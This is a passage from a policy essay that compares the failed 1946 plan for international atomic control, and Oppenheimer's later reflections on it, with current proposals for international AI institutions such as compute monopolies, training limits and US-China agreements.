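The first caveat is hard to reconcile with the word "overdetermined". Nobody can rerun 1946 with one obstacle removed, and the obstacles were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the strategic problems contributed to both the confusion and the lack of support. If distrust lay behind most of the obstacles, a large enough change in US-Soviet relations might have removed several at once, which is close to what Oppenheimer thought. Zaidi and Dafoe accordingly consider drastic alternatives, including Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, military parity between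 the two powers, and leaders far more worried about an arms race.

The best argument that a deal was possible is that the United States could have started before June 1946 and asked for less than the Board did. Roosevelt could have taken Bohr's advice in 1944, before Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to hurry. The Americans could later have offered to stop making bombs at the outset, which would have answered *Pravda*, and to exchange information about mines and plants at the same time as the Soviets, which would have answered Wallace. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs even in 1947, so it did not yet have a huge arsenal to bargain away. Stalin had approved inspection in principle by November 1946. Baruch's terms clearly did harm. Borghi thinks they effectively doomed the talks, and a reviewer in *American Scientist* writes that they made it easier for Molotov to dismiss the plan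 as a "veiled monopoly".

This case fails for 1946, mainly because of Stalin. Baruch made the plan easier to refuse, but that doesn't mean Stalin would have accepted the Board's version, which required foreign ownership of Soviet uranium. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil and already had his crash programme under way. In the United States, a softer offer would also have had to satisfy Congress and conservatives, and Truman had chosen Baruch because they trusted him.

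It is harder to rule out that an approach to Stalin in 1944 or early 1945 could have succeeded. Most of the evidence about his intentions comes from after Hiroshima, so we can only guess how he would have responded to an earlier offer, but Roosevelt showed no wish to make one.

### What Barnard and Oppenheimer said at other times

Barnard agreed with some of Oppenheimer's explanation. He told the Dartmouth students that the two sides did not start as equals, because one had the bomb. He said secrecy also weakened support at home, because listeners could never tell whether a speaker was holding something back. He also blamed manners, saying that some of America's neighbours had an inferiority complex and that America had a "high-hat complex".

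When Barnard joined the Board, he thought it "almost fantastic" to hope for agreement, even among Americans. He went ahead because he believed the danger was great enough to justify "taking long shots". This is a better defence of the 1946 plan than the one in Oppenheimer's essay, because it holds even if the plan never had a good chance of success.

In *The Open Mind*, eleven months after the essay, Oppenheimer defended the proposals more firmly. He found nothing in them to justify a troubled conscience, and said that the three Soviet states on the Commission had refused them even as a basis for discussion. But he was also a little more willing to suggest that other courses, taken in time, could have changed the outcome within limits, and spoke of "the doors once open and now closed". The United States was by then rearming. He accepted this "with misgivings" and saw no credible account of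 how American strength would lead to openness and peace.

In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), Oppenheimer wrote that there was no need to argue whether the proposals had been "stillborn", because they had been dead for a long time, "to the surprise of only a few". He now called them "modest suggestions", although in 1948 he had described the same plan as "a radical solution". Looking back, he dwelt on Soviet hostility and secrecy and no longer mentioned the contradiction in American policy.

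Oppenheimer had not given up on negotiation. He compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life, and thought people should be able to devise "less friendly proposals" to the Soviet Union. He did not say what these would contain, but proposals between open enemies could not depend on the mutual trust that the 1946 plan required. They would probably have looked more like the partial measures he had dismissed five years earlier.

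## How proposals for international AI institutions use the precedent

People who propose international institutions for AI seldom seem to cite Oppenheimer's 1948 essay. Zaidi and Dafoe list the 1946 report and a newspaper article Oppenheimer wrote in June 1946, but not the essay. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its references include nothing by Oppenheimer. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) want governments to reconsider the 1940s idea of international control and quote the 1946 report. One advocacy group calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. A Common Dreams article about Oppenheimer and world government does quote the essay.

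Writing on international AI institutions mentions Oppenheimer more often than it discusses his arguments. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* draws a lesson from officials who ignored his calls for international collaboration, although in 1946 the American government took much of his plan to the United Nations. The subheading of Bunk's *For Oppenheimer, a World Government Was the Only Way to Save Us* raises the possibility that a world republic could deal with "runaway artificial intelligence". In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz describe an interviewer asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis responded by calling for an international institution and gave the IAEA as an example.

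Hatz found that the IAEA is a popular model among writers on AI institutions. But the IAEA inspects plants that nations run themselves, so when Hassabis recommended it as a model, he was recommending the kind of partial measure that Oppenheimer had dismissed in 1948.

The American plan depended on four things that also matter for AI: an input that an authority could control, open research, a leading country willing to give up its lead, and talks between national leaders that covered their countries' wider relations. The first comes from the 1946 report and the other three from Oppenheimer's essay. Testing AI proposals against these conditions is an inference from his argument, since the AI writers do not apply this test to their own proposals.

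### A controllable input

For AI, the nearest equivalent to uranium is compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced models. Emery-Xu and colleagues count two other inputs, algorithms and data, but people can copy or steal those fairly easily. Advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates their production and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands.

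Emery-Xu and colleagues update the Acheson–Lilienthal report by applying joint development to AI. Under what they call an International Monopoly, one international body would control the supply of advanced chips, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. States and companies could still write code and analyse data, but nobody could build the most powerful systems without that body.

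The argument for preferring an international monopoly to inspection is much the same as in 1946. If nations keep large data centres and promise to train only permitted models, inspectors have to work out what the chips are computing, whereas under a monopoly they only have to find data centres that nations are not allowed to have. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring, though nations would give up some sovereignty.

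Critics reply that AI is unsuited to nuclear-style controls. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that nuclear agreements work because civil and military programmes are clearly distinct, which is not true of AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Kahn and Horowitz add that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.

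The difficulty of separating harmless AI work from dangerous work is a good argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is a weaker argument against the 1946 plan, which proposed joint development partly because peaceful and military atomic work overlapped. The critics do not distinguish between the two. If nobody can tell a harmless AI project from a dangerous one by inspecting it, the Board's reasoning applies to AI rather well. However, an authority that took over large-scale computing would be taking over part of the ordinary economy.

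A more serious problem is that a trained model can be copied. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are stored in a file. A thief who steals enough uranium-235 for one bomb has to steal more to make another, but a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they can store. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for governing compute in 2024, acknowledge this limit, and also that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They borrow the idea of controlling an input but do not treat chips and uranium as equivalent.

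Control over chips is most useful before and during training. After training, it limits how many copies of a model someone can run, but running a copy takes far less compute than training the model. An AI authority would have to guard its models' weights as well as its chips, and the Board's plan included no comparable task.

Compute is also becoming a looser constraint. Uranium is scarce for geological reasons, whereas chip-making is concentrated because of how the industry is organized today. Kahn and Horowitz point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a halving every six months in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. At that rate, a training run that needs 64 units of compute today would need one unit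 in three years, so any fixed limit would soon permit capabilities it once ruled out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that the body might abuse its power, that one state might capture it and shut the others out, and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. They suggest technical locks that would let a training run start only if each major power supplied a key, or putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them. They consider it too early to choose between the options, but judge a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI more feasible than a monopoly.

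### Openness

The proposal closest to Oppenheimer on secrecy is *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

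Plan A uses openness mainly for verification. If laboratories publish their research, governments can see what the others are doing and enforce limits on it. Oppenheimer wanted both openness and joint work, whereas Plan A leaves the work to several companies in several countries.

Oppenheimer was willing to share knowledge widely because he expected the international authority to hold the nuclear fuel. Publishing AI research is riskier because a better training method reduces the compute a secret project needs. Openness would help expose cheating, but it would also make cheating easier. Whether it helps on balance depends on how quickly methods improve and how well governments can account for their chips.

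Niels Bohr wanted an "open world" without scientific secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such a world might be undesirable if advanced AI makes highly destructive weapons easier to invent, because a single malicious person could then do enormous damage.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, take the opposite approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Oppenheimer had recognised that a ban on ideas is hard to enforce. Developing an algorithm requires no mine or factory, and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

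The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support to Plan A here. Hatz cites a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop the key ideas in AI from leaking. If rivals will learn most of the secrets anyway, publishing them gives away less than it first appears. But Plan A needs governments and companies to voluntarily publish what they now guard, and the companies make money from those secrets.

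### A leader willing to give up its lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up beneficial uses of more capable systems, and risks exposing sensitive information through verification. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

Their limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

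- Up to 10²² operations, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

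Nations and companies would still own the data centres, so this is a very strict but partial measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties back to 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, for instance, had no inspectors and covered weapons that nuclear weapons had made largely redundant. Scher and colleagues are therefore proposing an agreement without a clear precedent, though that does not make it impossible.

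The best-known argument for giving up a lead comes from a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND. As Hatz summarises it, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share a view of what a stable balance would be.

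The lesson is sound but incomplete, because Stalin would probably have refused fairer terms too. An offer that gives up the American lead removes one reason for China to say no and may leave others in place. Even the MIRI agreement might not look entirely equal from Beijing, because a freeze on new training would leave each side with the models it already had. (That is an inference, and Scher and colleagues may expect the difference to matter little once progress stops.)

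The United States has a smaller lead in AI than it had in atomic weapons in 1946, which could make the lead easier to give up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states accept limits more readily when they are unsure who would win a race. But they also warn that when competition is close, limits could keep several rivals just short of a breakthrough, each with a strong reason to cheat.

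American officials have shown little sign of wanting to give up their lead in AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The nuclear analogy is at least as useful to people who want to race as to those who want an international authority.

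The lead in AI also belongs largely to private companies. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could at least offer to hand them over. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Their decisions to release models could also eventually harm millions of people. An American president who wanted to put AI under international control would first have to establish domestic control over it.

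Emery-Xu and colleagues see some advantage in private ownership, because courts and regulators can fine companies for breaking rules that states ignore. They do not expect it to last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes more important to their power. The United Nations would be poorly suited to host an arrangement that included companies, because organisations like it are often strongly opposed to direct private participation, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law.

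The economic incentives are also different. Oppenheimer saw that the atomic plan was weak because it had too little to offer, with useful atomic power still decades away. AI is already in commercial use around the world, so an international body would have real benefits to share. But governments and companies can get many of those benefits without joining, and they would have much more to lose by handing over the technology.

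### Talks between leaders

Scher and colleagues propose starting with the United States and China, which would avoid the late, low-level approach that Oppenheimer complained of. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, and others would join later. The 2029 deal in Plan A also begins with these two countries.

A council of two, China and the United States, would have the same problem Baruch saw in the veto. The coalition could put sanctions on a smaller country that broke the rules, but neither founding member could outvote the other. If one cheated, the other could only retaliate or leave. Barnard had dismissed the veto as irrelevant to the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more worried about AI. Agreements between rivals normally rest on the threat of later retaliation, and a country that secretly built a sufficiently powerful AI might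 make retaliation impossible. Verification would therefore have to catch a violation early enough for others to stop it.

Governments are a long way from any such agreement. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in late 2024, did not mention an international AI agency, although the secretary-general had been enthusiastic about one early on. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes the political appetite for anything like the IAEA as non-existent. The United States has rejected global governance of AI. The Security Council held a session on AI on 23 September 2026, but the United States can veto any binding decision there, as the Soviet Union could in 1946. The Soviet Union was behind in atomic technology when it refused international control, whereas the United States leads in AI.

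Direct contact between Washington and Beijing looks a little more promising. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments have since discussed an AI hotline. A hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and it requires very little trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, while they were still building nuclear weapons in large numbers. An AI hotline would not limit what either side develops, so it is a much smaller step than the change in relations that Oppenheimer wanted.

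Oppenheimer would also have recognised the gap between AI policy and the rest of American policy towards China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to slow Chinese AI. A joint authority would need China to trust American intentions in the same field where the United States is trying to hold it back. The chip restrictions could be something to bargain with, which is an important difference from 1946. An American president could offer to relax them in return for monitoring, but this would give up part of the American lead.

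Many critics of the nuclear analogy say that agreement will not come without a shock. Kahn and Horowitz write that nuclear controls relied on a unique global consensus about the danger, which came from the destructive use of the bomb. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that its risks are subtler and depend more on theory.

The objection is fair as a description, but the events of 1946 suggest that a shock is not enough to produce an agreement. The talks failed even though Hiroshima was recent, and the bombing also led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program. An AI disaster could likewise convince governments both that the technology is dangerous and that they must not come second.

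### Whether the analogy needs a close match

Hatz replies that the critics expect too much similarity between AI and the bomb. She found that researchers use nuclear history in three ways that do not require a close resemblance. They base concepts on it, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal for rivals to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They also draw warnings from policies that failed. Finally, they use it to widen the range of options people will discuss, because an international monopoly sounds less outlandish to people who know that the American government proposed one in 1946.

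She selected studies that explicitly drew on nuclear history to discuss AI, so most of their writers presumably already thought the comparison worthwhile. Her review can show how they use the analogy, but not whether it has improved their conclusions.

Her argument is strongest for concepts and options. A concept can be useful even if it only helps describe how two cases differ, and the 1946 proposal is a real example of official ambition whatever one thinks of AI. Warnings require the cases to be more similar than she allows. A policy that failed in one field is a warning for another only if the causes of the failure are present in both. Judging whether China's leaders are as committed to building superintelligence as Stalin was to building a bomb requires evidence about China today, which the records of 1946 cannot provide.
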